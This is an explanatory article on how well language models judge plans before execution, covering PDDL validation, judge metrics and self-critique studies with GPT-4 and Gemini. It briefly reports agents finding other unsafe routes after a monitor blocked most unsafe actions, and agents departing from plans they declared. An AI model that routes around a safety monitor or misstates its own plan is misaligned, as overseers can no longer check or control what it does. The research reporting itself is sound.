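# How reliable are language models at judging plans before they are executed?

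## What does it mean to judge a plan before it is executed?

A plan is a proposed sequence of steps for reaching a goal, written down before anyone carries it out. Language models now write many plans. For example, a coding agent lists the files it will change, a web agent lists the pages it will visit, and a research assistant lists the experiments it would run. Language models also judge plans, and they nearly always give an answer when asked whether a plan will work. A plan judge is a language model that accepts, rejects, scores or ranks plans without seeing the results of running them. How far to trust its answer depends a good deal on the question, because "is this a good plan?" can mean at least three different things.

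### Verifying, ranking and forecasting

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. An engineer proposes to copy the data, point the website at the new server, and delete the old one.

Verifying a plan means deciding whether it is valid. A plan is valid if each step is possible when its turn comes and the goal is achieved after the last step. If the website needs a password that no step sets up, the plan is invalid, however good the engineer is. The answer is yes or no, and it doesn't depend on what other plans are available.

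Ranking means deciding which plans are better than others. Two valid plans can differ in cost, speed or risk. The judge only has to get the order right, so it can rank two plans correctly even if both would fail.

Forecasting means giving the probability that an attempt will succeed, which depends on who makes the attempt, what tools they have, and luck. A valid plan deserves a low forecast if a weak agent will carry it out. A judge can also forecast fairly well without finding flaws in any plan. If nine in ten migrations of a certain kind fail, a 10% chance of success is a reasonable forecast for each one, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them.

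People often ask a model for a score out of ten and use it for all three purposes. A model's good record at one is weak evidence that it is reliable at the other two.

### Why anyone judges in advance

The obvious reason to judge a plan before executing it is that trying it out may do too much damage. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives examples of damage that an agent may be unable to undo: a misconfigured deployment, a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment and a collision.

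One could instead check each action just before it happens, but the checker then wouldn't see the agent's whole route, as someone reading the full plan beforehand would. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents handling transactions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main claims their lowest grade of certainty.

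Judging a plan before it is executed avoids outcome bias, the tendency of people who know how a decision turned out to rate it by its result, even when luck determined the result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students a story about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician had the same information whether the operation succeeded or failed, but the mean rating was 0.85 when it succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

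The original study had only twenty students, and each rated both endings, so some remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart story with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The gap in ratings between the two endings was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64.

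Baron and Hershey note that using an outcome to judge a decision isn't always a mistake. A bad result may hint at something that the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't. It may also help the judge estimate the odds if the same decision will come up again. The bias occurs when the judge already has all of that information and still lets the result count.

Whether language models share the bias is harder to say, and the evidence is indirect. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-32B, score 1,255 finished runs in which coding agents wrote tests for known bugs. A hidden check using the real bug fix established which tests were good. Given one run with a good test and one without, picked at random, the judge scored the good one higher about 73% of the time. When the researchers also gave the judge the result of running each test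 on the buggy code, the figure rose to 83%. So knowing a result does change a model's scores. This doesn't show bias in the psychologists' sense, because every good test had failed on the buggy code, as it should, so the result was legitimate evidence of a test's quality.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of pure luck. The study gave 11 models 256 invented work tasks, each with two tools and a log of how often each tool had succeeded. In the relevant cases, the previous run had used the more reliable tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a "lesson" from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, given the full log, then picked a tool for the next run. It picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time when it was also given the lesson, and 0.4% of the time when it was given an irrelevant note instead. Most of the effect came from tasks whose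 log didn't state that failures were independent, where a reader might reasonably suspect that the more reliable tool had just broken. Five of the 11 models, all from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed at most a small effect.

A judge who evaluates a plan before it is executed can't credit it for good luck or blame it for bad luck, because there is no result yet. But the judge also has much less information to go on.

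### A case where every verdict has an answer

Most plans have to be tried before anyone can be certain whether they will work. Classical planning is the exception because it covers problems in which the planner knows the whole starting situation, every available action, and exactly what each action does. This is why much of the research on plan judges starts with classical planning.

Researchers state these problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) describes the two parts of a PDDL problem. A domain file defines the kinds of objects, the relations that can hold between them, and the actions. A task file names the particular objects, the starting state and the goal. A state is a list of the facts that are true at a given moment. Each action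 has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the list or deletes from it.

Blocksworld is the field's standard toy example. A robot hand moves blocks about on a table, one at a time. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, or stack it on one. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

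```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (clear ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

The hand can pick up block x if nothing lies on x, x is on the table, and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds x, and those three facts are no longer true.

Now suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C sits on A, and the goal is to have A on B. Here is a four-step plan, with the state after each step.

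| Step | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A and B on the table, C on A; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1. Unstack C from A | C on A, C clear, hand empty: all true | A and B on the table, both clear; hand holds C |
| 2. Put down C | Hand holds C: true | A, B and C on the table, all clear; hand empty |
| 3. Pick up A | A on the table, A clear, hand empty: all true | B and C on the table, both clear; hand holds A |
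| 4. Stack A on B | Hand holds A, B clear: both true | A on B; B and C on the table; A and C clear; hand empty |

Every precondition held when its step came up, and the final state contains the goal, so the plan is valid.

If step 2 is left out, the hand unstacks C from A as before, and the next action is to pick up A. A is on the table and clear, but the third precondition, an empty hand, fails because the hand still holds C. The trace stops there, and the plan is invalid.

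The shortened plan reads well in English: take C off A, pick up A, put it on B. The error is easy to miss because anyone following the plan would put C down without being told to. A reader who fills in that step without noticing has approved a different plan from the one written.

A plan can also fail by not reaching its goal, even if every action is allowed. Without its last step, the plan stops after step 3 with A in the hand and nothing on B.

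A plan validator is a program that carries out this trace. The usual choice is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which began as a tool for the 2002 planning competition, where it checked several thousand plans. Its definition of a valid plan also covers timing and continuous change, such as a battery running down, but a problem like Blocksworld needs only a simpler version. The trace begins at the starting state, S₀. For each action in turn, the preconditions must hold in the current state Sᵢ. To get the next state, Sᵢ₊₁, the validator removes the facts that the action deletes and then puts in the facts that it adds. A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the final state also satisfies the goal. An executable plan has only one such trace, so two people who accept the description of the problem have no grounds to disagree about whether the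 plan is valid.

VAL can also report which fact was missing. Under the rules set out by Howey and colleagues, its advice for the three-step plan would be to make "hand empty" true before picking up A. The advice generally does not name an action that would make the missing fact true.

Researchers call a validator sound if it never accepts an invalid plan. Soundness is relative to the formal description the validator is given, and VAL's description covers only A, B, C and the hand. Within that limit, VAL can trace plans that would be tedious to check by eye. Corrêa and colleagues generated Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and the plans can exceed 1,000 steps.

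A validator's verdicts don't depend on names, so they stay the same if words like "pick-up" and "clear" are replaced throughout with random strings. Researchers use these obfuscated domains to test whether a model follows the logic of a problem or relies on familiar words. When Corrêa and colleagues obfuscated a set of 360 planning problems, the number that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell from 245 to 231, while the number solved by DeepSeek-R1, an older model, fell from 157 to 93. These scores measure how well the models write plans, which is a different skill from judging them. The researchers checked every plan with the validator VAL, because a plan from a language model isn't guaranteed to be correct.

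### How to score a judge

One can count a judge's mistakes by comparing its verdicts with an answer key, which may come from a validator or from a record of what happened when the plan was executed. Accepting an invalid or failing plan is a false positive, and rejecting a valid or succeeding one is a false negative.

Approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one are seldom equally harmful. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that when a judge evaluates finished agent runs, a false pass certifies a broken agent, while a false fail leads to a retry or a discarded sample. With plans, however, rejecting a good one may well be the worse error if good plans are rare and a failed attempt does little harm.

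Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, doesn't distinguish between accepting bad plans and rejecting good ones. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023), GPT-4 judged Blocksworld plans with 61% accuracy but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Accuracy misleads most when the base rate, the share of all plans that would work, is far from one half. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans would work, and a judge is wrong about a tenth of the good plans and a tenth of the bad ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but 95 of the 140 plans it accepts would fail.

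| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan works | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Plan fails | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 900 of the 1,000 plans, so its accuracy is 90%. Yet 95 of the 140 plans it accepts fail, or about two in three. A judge that rejected every plan would be useless, but its accuracy would be higher, at 95%. If 500 of the 1,000 plans worked and the judge kept the same error rates, it would accept 450 good plans and 50 bad ones, so only a tenth of the accepted plans would fail. Working out how likely an accepted plan is to succeed therefore requires the base rate, which is the share of all plans that work, as well as the judge's error rates.

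Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, so their number of errors depends on the cutoff for accepting a plan. Researchers avoid this problem by using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The 73% and 83% in the bug-test experiment are AUROCs of 0.728 and 0.831. AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, and doesn't depend on the base rate. This makes it useful for comparing judges across collections of plans, but a high AUROC, such as the 0.90 of the judge in the table, doesn't guarantee that most of the plans a judge accepts will succeed.

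A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the plans to which it gives a 70% chance succeed, and likewise at every other level. The usual way to measure calibration is to sort the forecasts into groups (often ten), compare the average forecast in each group with the share of plans that succeeded, and average the gaps. A judge can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, a judge that gave each of the 1,000 plans in the table a 5% chance would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5. If it instead gave every success 30% and every failure 20%, its AUROC would be 1, but it would be poorly calibrated.

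The Brier score depends on both. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. The judge that always answered "5%" would get 0.0475, which looks excellent next to the 0.25 from always answering "50%", but the whole difference comes from knowing the base rate.

Many studies report the correlation between a judge's scores and the plans' success, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. This measure is the easiest to over-interpret. Suppose a judge gives high scores to plans for easy tasks and low scores to plans for hard ones. Its scores will correlate with success across the whole collection even if it can't tell a good plan from a bad one for the same task. Such a judge may help predict whether a plan will succeed, but it can't rank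 competing plans, so a fair test of ranking compares plans for the same task.

A judge's score can also correlate with outcomes only because it reflects information people already had. Yan and colleagues tested for this in judges of finished runs by measuring how much each score improved predictions that already used the run's visible result and cost. The four weaker judges made no improvement that the researchers could distinguish from zero. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five, added 0.050 to the AUROC, but only 0.020 once the predictions included simple counts, such as how many files the agent had read. A judge that sees only the plan is worth testing in the same way, against a guess based on the plan's length and the task's difficulty.

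### Valid on paper, failing in the world

A validator's verdict is certain only for the description it checks, so a plan it approves can still fail in at least three ways when executed.

The description may be wrong or incomplete. If someone has glued C to A, the four-step plan is still valid in PDDL but fails at step 1 when executed. Outside toy problems, someone has to write the description, which is hard to do well. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL kept the intended meaning.

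Classical planning assumes that an action always has its stated effect, but real actions sometimes don't. The bypass operation was a reasonable decision even though it had an 8% chance of killing the patient. Small risks also add up over a long plan, even when no single step looks risky. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of working, the whole plan has about a 67% chance of working.

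The executor, the agent or program that carries out the plan, may also depart from it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that agents free to act step by step followed their declared steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Departing from a plan can also help. An agent that monitors what it is doing may start the three-step Blocksworld plan, notice that it is holding block C, put it down, and finish the job. A judge would then have been right to reject the plan as invalid but wrong to predict failure on the same grounds.

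## Why did self-critique fail on classical planning problems?

A language model that can find flaws in plans should be able to fix its own plans before anyone carries them out. In self-critique, the model writes a plan, checks it, and revises it based on its own criticism until it approves the plan or runs out of attempts. By 2023 several research groups had reported that this process improved models' answers. Researchers at Arizona State University tested it with GPT-4, a leading model at the time but now several generations old, on puzzles where a program could check every verdict. GPT-4 judged its own work poorly, and it failed in opposite ways on different puzzles.

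### A judge that approved almost everything

Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 random Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote each plan from a prompt containing the rules, one solved example and the new problem. It then judged the plan in a separate query containing the rules, the problem and the plan, with no required format for its criticism. If it rejected the plan, it received the criticism and tried again. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a plan or after 15 rounds, and the validator VAL checked the final plan.

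GPT-4 solved 40 of the problems in a single attempt and 55 with self-critique. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that some of the gain may come from having more attempts. The judge approved 54 of the 55 valid plans but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones, so 41% of its 92 approvals were wrong. When VAL judged the plans instead, the same loop solved 88 problems.

### A judge that rejected almost everything

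Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran the self-critique loop on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 problems of each kind. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network, using as few colours as possible, so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The other two puzzles were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but obscures them by renaming the terms, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and holding it becomes "pain".

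The researchers also tested the judge outside the loop, on a fixed set of right and wrong answers to each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 18.55% | 15.48% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.09% |

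Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. With 100 problems per puzzle, the drop from 16% to 2% in graph colouring is unlikely to be chance, though the drop from 5% to 3% easily could be.

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected over 95% of the correct answers. Its accuracy doesn't show this because most answers in the fixed sets were wrong. In Mystery Blocksworld, it judged 79.6% of the plans correctly but accepted only 5 of 500, and rejecting every plan would have scored 79.4%. In graph colouring, it scored 72.4%, below the 76.4% from rejecting everything. Only 5 of the 30 colourings it accepted were correct (17%), compared with 24% of the whole set, so its approval was no reason to trust a colouring.

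A strict judge can make the results worse than having no judge at all, because the loop discards any answer the judge rejects. If the first answer is right and the judge rejects it, the planner changes it, and the run may end on a wrong one. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tracked this in an earlier graph-colouring experiment. In 40 of 100 runs the planner produced a correct colouring at some point, but the judge rejected every one. Only one of these was returned, because it came last before the loop ran out of rounds. The judge approved a colouring in only four runs, and all four were wrong.

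The problem was milder in the Game of 24. GPT-4 judged 87% of the fixed set correctly, but only about 5 in 100 of its first answers were right. At the error rates in the table, it would accept 4 of those 5 and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the answers it approved in the first round would be wrong. The actual results were probably worse, because GPT-4 judged only 71% of its own answers correctly.

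Self-critique did help on Blocksworld. It solved 55% of the problems, compared with 42% when GPT-4 wrote 15 plans and the most common one was kept. GPT-4 accepted most valid plans, so the loop seldom lost a good one, and rejecting a bad plan gave the planner another chance. A judge doesn't need to be very reliable to improve on a planner that fails most of the time, but the user still can't tell which of the approved plans are bad.

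### Why one study found 84% and the other 19%

The two Blocksworld experiments report very different rates of GPT-4 approving invalid plans, but the rates measure different things. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it approved 38 of 45 (84%), while Stechly and colleagues found that it approved 64 of 345 (18.55%).

The 84% counts only each run's final plan, and a run ends as soon as the judge approves a plan. When the judge correctly rejects an invalid plan, the planner replaces it if rounds remain, and that verdict isn't counted. The only rejected plans counted are those from runs that reached the round limit. There were eight, seven invalid and one valid.

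Valmeekam and colleagues report an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, so the judge checked about 348 plans over 100 problems. It approved 92 and rejected about 256. If nearly all of the rejected plans were invalid, the judge approved 38 of about 294 invalid plans, or 13%. If 50 of the rejected plans were valid, the rate would be 16%. Both rough estimates are close to the later study's 18.55% and far below 84%.

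The same effect would appear with a fairly careful judge, because the loop keeps submitting new plans until the judge approves one. Suppose the judge approves one in eight invalid plans, and the planner never writes a valid one. If the judge's errors are independent, it will approve an invalid plan within 15 rounds in about 87% of runs.

The loop also distorts the false negative rate, but in the opposite direction, making it look too low, because a valid plan that the judge wrongly rejects usually drops out of the count as well. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore recorded only one false negative among 55 valid plans, while Stechly and colleagues found 24 among 155.

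So the 84% shows that failed runs of this loop usually end with the judge approving a bad plan, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 approves an invalid plan when given one.

The 18.55% also depends on which invalid plans the researchers chose. Their appendix breaks down the 500 Blocksworld plans by type. In the table below, "Correct reason" means that GPT-4 also identified the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the goals that the plan missed.

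| Type of plan | Plans | Correct verdict | Correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100 | 78 | – |
| Contains an impossible step | 100 | 70 | 8 |
| Possible, but misses the goal | 100 | 98 | 12 |
| Random actions | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| Written by GPT-4: valid | 55 | 53 | – |
| Written by GPT-4: contains an impossible step | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Written by GPT-4: misses the goal | 5 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4 rejected every random plan, but it approved 30% of the plans that were sensible except for an impossible step, and 17 of its own 45 invalid plans (38%). Excluding the random plans would raise its overall rate of wrongly approving invalid plans. In practice, a plan judge will mostly be used on plausible plans from a competent planner, so the 38% is probably the best guide to GPT-4's reliability, although the sample is small.

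The accuracy that Stechly and colleagues report for GPT-4 as a judge of Blocksworld plans also doesn't match its error counts. They report 359 correct out of 500, or 71.8%, but if GPT-4 accepted 64 invalid plans and rejected 24 valid ones, it made 88 mistakes and was right 412 times, or 82.4%. The difference of 53 equals the number of valid plans written by GPT-4 that the judge accepted, so the accuracy figure may have left those out. The gaps for two other Blocksworld prompts are 55 and 49, which fits this explanation because GPT-4 wrote 55 valid plans in total.

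The table above doesn't fully agree with the error counts either. It contains the same 24 false negatives but only 49 false positives, which would put accuracy at 85.4% and the false-positive rate at 14.2%. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) repeats the figures 359, 64 and 24. GPT-4 therefore probably judged 82% to 85% of these plans correctly, rather than 72%. The correction makes it look like a better judge of Blocksworld plans but doesn't affect the other three puzzles, whose figures add up.

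### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The last column of the table is the most damaging for self-critique. GPT-4 rejected 70 of the 100 plans that contained an impossible step, but correctly explained the error in only 8 of them. Of 40 plans it had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained none correctly. The test was strict, since GPT-4 had to name both the action and its unmet preconditions. But the explanations matter because the loop sends them back to the planner, and a false one can lead the planner to fix the wrong thing even when the rejection is correct.

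In the 2023 study, GPT-4 invented edges for 72 of the 100 correct graph colourings, typically by claiming that an edge joined two points of the same colour. One published example has 14 points, 17 edges and three mistakes: the edges between points 9 and 11, 10 and 13, and 11 and 13 each join two points of the same colour. GPT-4 identified only the first mistake and also wrongly flagged points 0 and 3, which no edge joins.

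This habit may explain why GPT-4 rejected so many correct colourings. Even a correct colouring of 14 points with three colours has at least 26 pairs of points that share a colour. A judge that looks for such pairs without carefully checking whether an edge joins them will always find a reason to reject the colouring.

In Blocksworld, GPT-4 failed to track where the blocks were. In one published run, orange started on yellow, yellow on red, and blue alone on the table. The goal was a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red, and red on orange. GPT-4's first plan failed at step 9, which called for picking up red while blue was on top of it. As the judge, GPT-4 rejected this plan but put the error at step 7, on the grounds that yellow couldn't move because blue was on top of it, when blue was actually on red.

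The second plan tried to put orange on red, which already had blue on it, and this time the judge described the error correctly. The third plan fixed that error, and every step in it was possible, but it ended with yellow on orange, orange on blue, and blue on red, which met only one of the three goals. The judge approved it anyway, and the run ended.

In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 misread preconditions that were stated in its prompt. In another published run, the first action required three facts, all of which the problem stated, but GPT-4 rejected the plan on the grounds that one was missing. The plan was invalid, but the error was at step 3. When the planner proposed the same first action again, GPT-4 listed all three facts as true and still declared the action impossible.

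GPT-4's arithmetic critiques could be just as bad. In one example from the Game of 24, the judge rejected an answer and offered (11 − 2) × 5 + 8 as the correct one, which equals 53 instead of 24.

Bad criticism did more damage because GPT-4 usually followed it. In the 2023 graph-colouring study, Stechly and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-4 false feedback, claiming that a correctly coloured edge was wrong. By their count, GPT-4 followed it 94% of the time, the same rate as for true feedback about a single mistake.

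In graph colouring, the false critiques did less harm than the judge's failure to stop when the planner had found a correct colouring. The planner still found one at some point in 40 of 100 runs, about as often as when it received accurate feedback from an exact checker.

### The same failure on ordinary questions

Self-critique had similar trouble outside formal puzzles. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop the reviews as soon as an answer was right, which prevented GPT-4 from replacing correct answers with wrong ones, as it had when relying on its own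 judgement.

The wording of the request mattered too. One of the prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which suggests that there are some. When Huang and colleagues asked a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on the maths problems fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question. With the same wording, the accuracy of Llama 2, a weaker model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% after two rounds.

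Leading questions can't fully explain the planning results. GPT-4 was too lenient in Blocksworld and far too strict in graph colouring, even though both prompts asked it to confirm a correct answer or explain what was wrong with an incorrect one.

### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for self-critique often rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. For many problems this is true of algorithms. A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each edge once and comparing the colours at its two ends, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds a colouring with the fewest possible colours for every large graph. Tracing a plan through its steps also takes much less work than searching through all possible plans.

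The Arizona State researchers object that a short checking procedure helps only someone who carries it out. They think a language model may be doing something closer to "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles what usually follows similar text in its training data. If so, the model doesn't run the procedure, and its success depends on whether the question resembles text it was trained on. In *Can large language models reason and plan?*, Kambhampati accepts that people can sometimes correct their own mistaken guesses by criticising them, but sees no basis for assuming that language models can.

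The best evidence for this view comes from comparing the two versions of Blocksworld, which differ only in the names they use. GPT-4 accepted 78 of 100 valid plans that the researchers supplied in ordinary Blocksworld but only 3 of 100 in Mystery Blocksworld, so its judgement evidently depended on familiar words. Graph colouring also supports the objection. The graphs had only 24 edges on average, so each check was short and simple, but GPT-4 still couldn't tell good colourings from bad ones.

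The other two puzzles fit the retrieval theory less well. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 79% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, although it found a right answer itself only 5% of the time. In Blocksworld, it accepted 85% of the valid plans and 19% of the invalid ones. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the solve rates, because guessing gives the right verdict half the time but almost never produces a right answer. Still, GPT-4 accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones, so it could judge many answers that it would have struggled to produce. The retrieval theory doesn't rule this out, since some errors may look wrong in a familiar way, but then it doesn't predict which puzzles a model will be able to judge.

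Another, simpler explanation for some of the failures is that GPT-4 had little chance to work through the plan before judging it. The usual prompts for Blocksworld and graph colouring asked for a verdict, followed by an explanation only if the answer was wrong. Tracing a ten-step plan means updating the state ten times, and a model that must give its verdict first can't write any of those states down beforehand.

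Stechly and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 reason step by step before giving its verdict. In the Game of 24, its accuracy rose from 87.0% to 98.8%, and the self-critique loop solved 32% of problems, up from 3%. This was close to the 38% solved with an exact checker, but the judge had to write 17 times as much text. Such a large improvement is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the model can only retrieve. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) add later evidence against that claim in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in the written reasoning of a range of open-weight models and found that the models could correct them later in the same response, even without special training for long reasoning.

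A check that is easy for a program may still be hard for a language model, even when the model reasons step by step. In Blocksworld, step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4 stricter. The share of invalid plans it accepted fell from 18.55% to 7.6%, but the share of valid plans it rejected rose from 15.48% to 23.9%. The self-critique loop solved 53% of the problems, about the same as without step-by-step reasoning. In graph colouring, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct answers, and the loop solved none of the 100 problems. In Mystery Blocksworld, it rejected 75 of 103 valid plans, even when it could write out every step.

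## Can newer models check a plan step by step?

Writing out the steps barely helped GPT-4 on planning problems, but models a year or two newer did much better once researchers told them exactly how to trace a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested self-critique with models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro (*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, 2025). On some kinds of problem, the model's own critiques were nearly as useful as a real validator.

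### Telling the model how to trace a plan

The loop resembles the one that failed with GPT-4. For each new attempt, the planner's prompt includes every rejected plan and its critique. The loop allows ten revisions, or eleven plans in total. VAL then scores the last plan.

The main change is in the critique prompt. It contains the PDDL domain definition and gives three instructions for every action in the plan:

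1. Take the action's preconditions from the domain definition.
2. Check whether they hold.
3. Apply the action and write down the resulting state.

The prompt also tells the model not to skip any action, and to finish by declaring the plan correct, wrong, or short of its goal. The model essentially follows VAL's procedure in writing. In some runs, it wrote five separate critiques of each plan, and the majority verdict counted.

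In one published run, blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 start out stacked in that order from bottom to top, and block 3 is alone on the table. The goal is to have block 2 on block 5, block 3 on block 2, and block 1 on block 4. The first plan has twelve steps. The judge traces the first eight correctly and rejects the ninth, which picks up block 2 while block 3 is on top of it. The judge also wrongly states that block 2 isn't on the table, where the plan put it at step 4. The second and third plans fail for other reasons, which the judge explains correctly.

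At the end of the run, the appendix shows a fourth plan that is an exact copy of the first, invalid one. In the critique printed below it, the judge traces and approves a different, eight-step plan, which is valid. This may be an editing error, but if it isn't, the judge approved a plan it had not been given.

### How much of the gain comes from good checking?

On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% in one attempt and 85.5% with self-critique. Adding voting raised this to 89.3%. Some of the improvement may come from trying more often, since the self-critique loop allowed up to eleven attempts.

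A fairer comparison is with the same loop with VAL as the judge. Both loops allow the same number of attempts, so any gap between them comes from the model's mistakes as a judge, including unhelpful explanations. The last column below divides the gain from self-critique by the gain from using VAL.

| Problems | One attempt | Model judges | VAL judges | Share of VAL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
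| The same, with voting | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% | 95% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Logistics, harder set | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
| Mini-Grid, harder set | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| The same, with voting | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% | all of it |

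Logistics problems involve delivering packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid a robot finds its way through rooms using keys.

Self-critique captured most of the available gain on the easier sets and less on the harder ones. The difference was clearest in Blocksworld. With VAL as the judge, the loop did about equally well on the smaller and larger problems (91.5% and 92.7%), so the planner could handle the larger ones. With the model as the judge, it scored 6 points lower on the smaller problems and 13 points lower on the larger ones. Problems with more blocks usually need longer plans, which give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The result on the harder Mini-Grid set is more difficult to interpret because its problems have long descriptions, and the loop stops early when its prompt gets too long.

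In Mystery Blocksworld, the planner limited the results, since it reached only 37.3% even with a perfect judge. Voting's half-point lead could easily be due to chance. Still, this judge can't have rejected nearly every valid plan, as GPT-4 did on the version of the puzzle it was given, because the loop would then have lost most of its correct answers.

A loop can match VAL's solve rate even if its judge's approvals are unreliable, because approving a bad plan doesn't lower the solve rate if the planner would never have found a good one. Over 60% of the final Mystery Blocksworld plans were invalid, and we can't tell from the solve rate how many of them the judge had approved. When Bohnet and colleagues tracked the judge's errors on Blocksworld, false positives were the most common kind and false negatives were very rare. So someone using this loop would seldom lose a good plan but would sometimes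 receive a bad one marked as correct, and such errors build up over the rounds.

### What made the difference

The models were newer than GPT-4 and the prompt was more detailed, so either could explain the improvement. To find out how much the prompt mattered, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of it one after another and tested each version on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The prompt in each row below also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

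| Critique prompt | First attempt | After the loop | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| No domain definition | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| No three-part instruction | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| No instruction to verify each action | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last prompt still told the model to evaluate the plan carefully and to use chain-of-thought (reasoning in writing before answering), but almost none of the gain remained, so a general request to think carefully clearly wasn't enough. The largest single drop came from removing the three-part instruction. Because the cuts were cumulative, their order may have affected the size of each drop, so the table doesn't show exactly how much each part contributed.

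The judge seems to have approved many invalid plans, based on the number of model calls. Each round takes two calls, one to write the plan and one to criticise it, so the total for the shortest prompt works out to about 1,700 critiques over 1,000 problems. A run in which the judge never approves a plan uses at least ten critiques, so there were at most about 80 such runs. The other 920 or so must have ended with an approval. Only 575 of the final plans were valid, so more than a third of the approvals were wrong.

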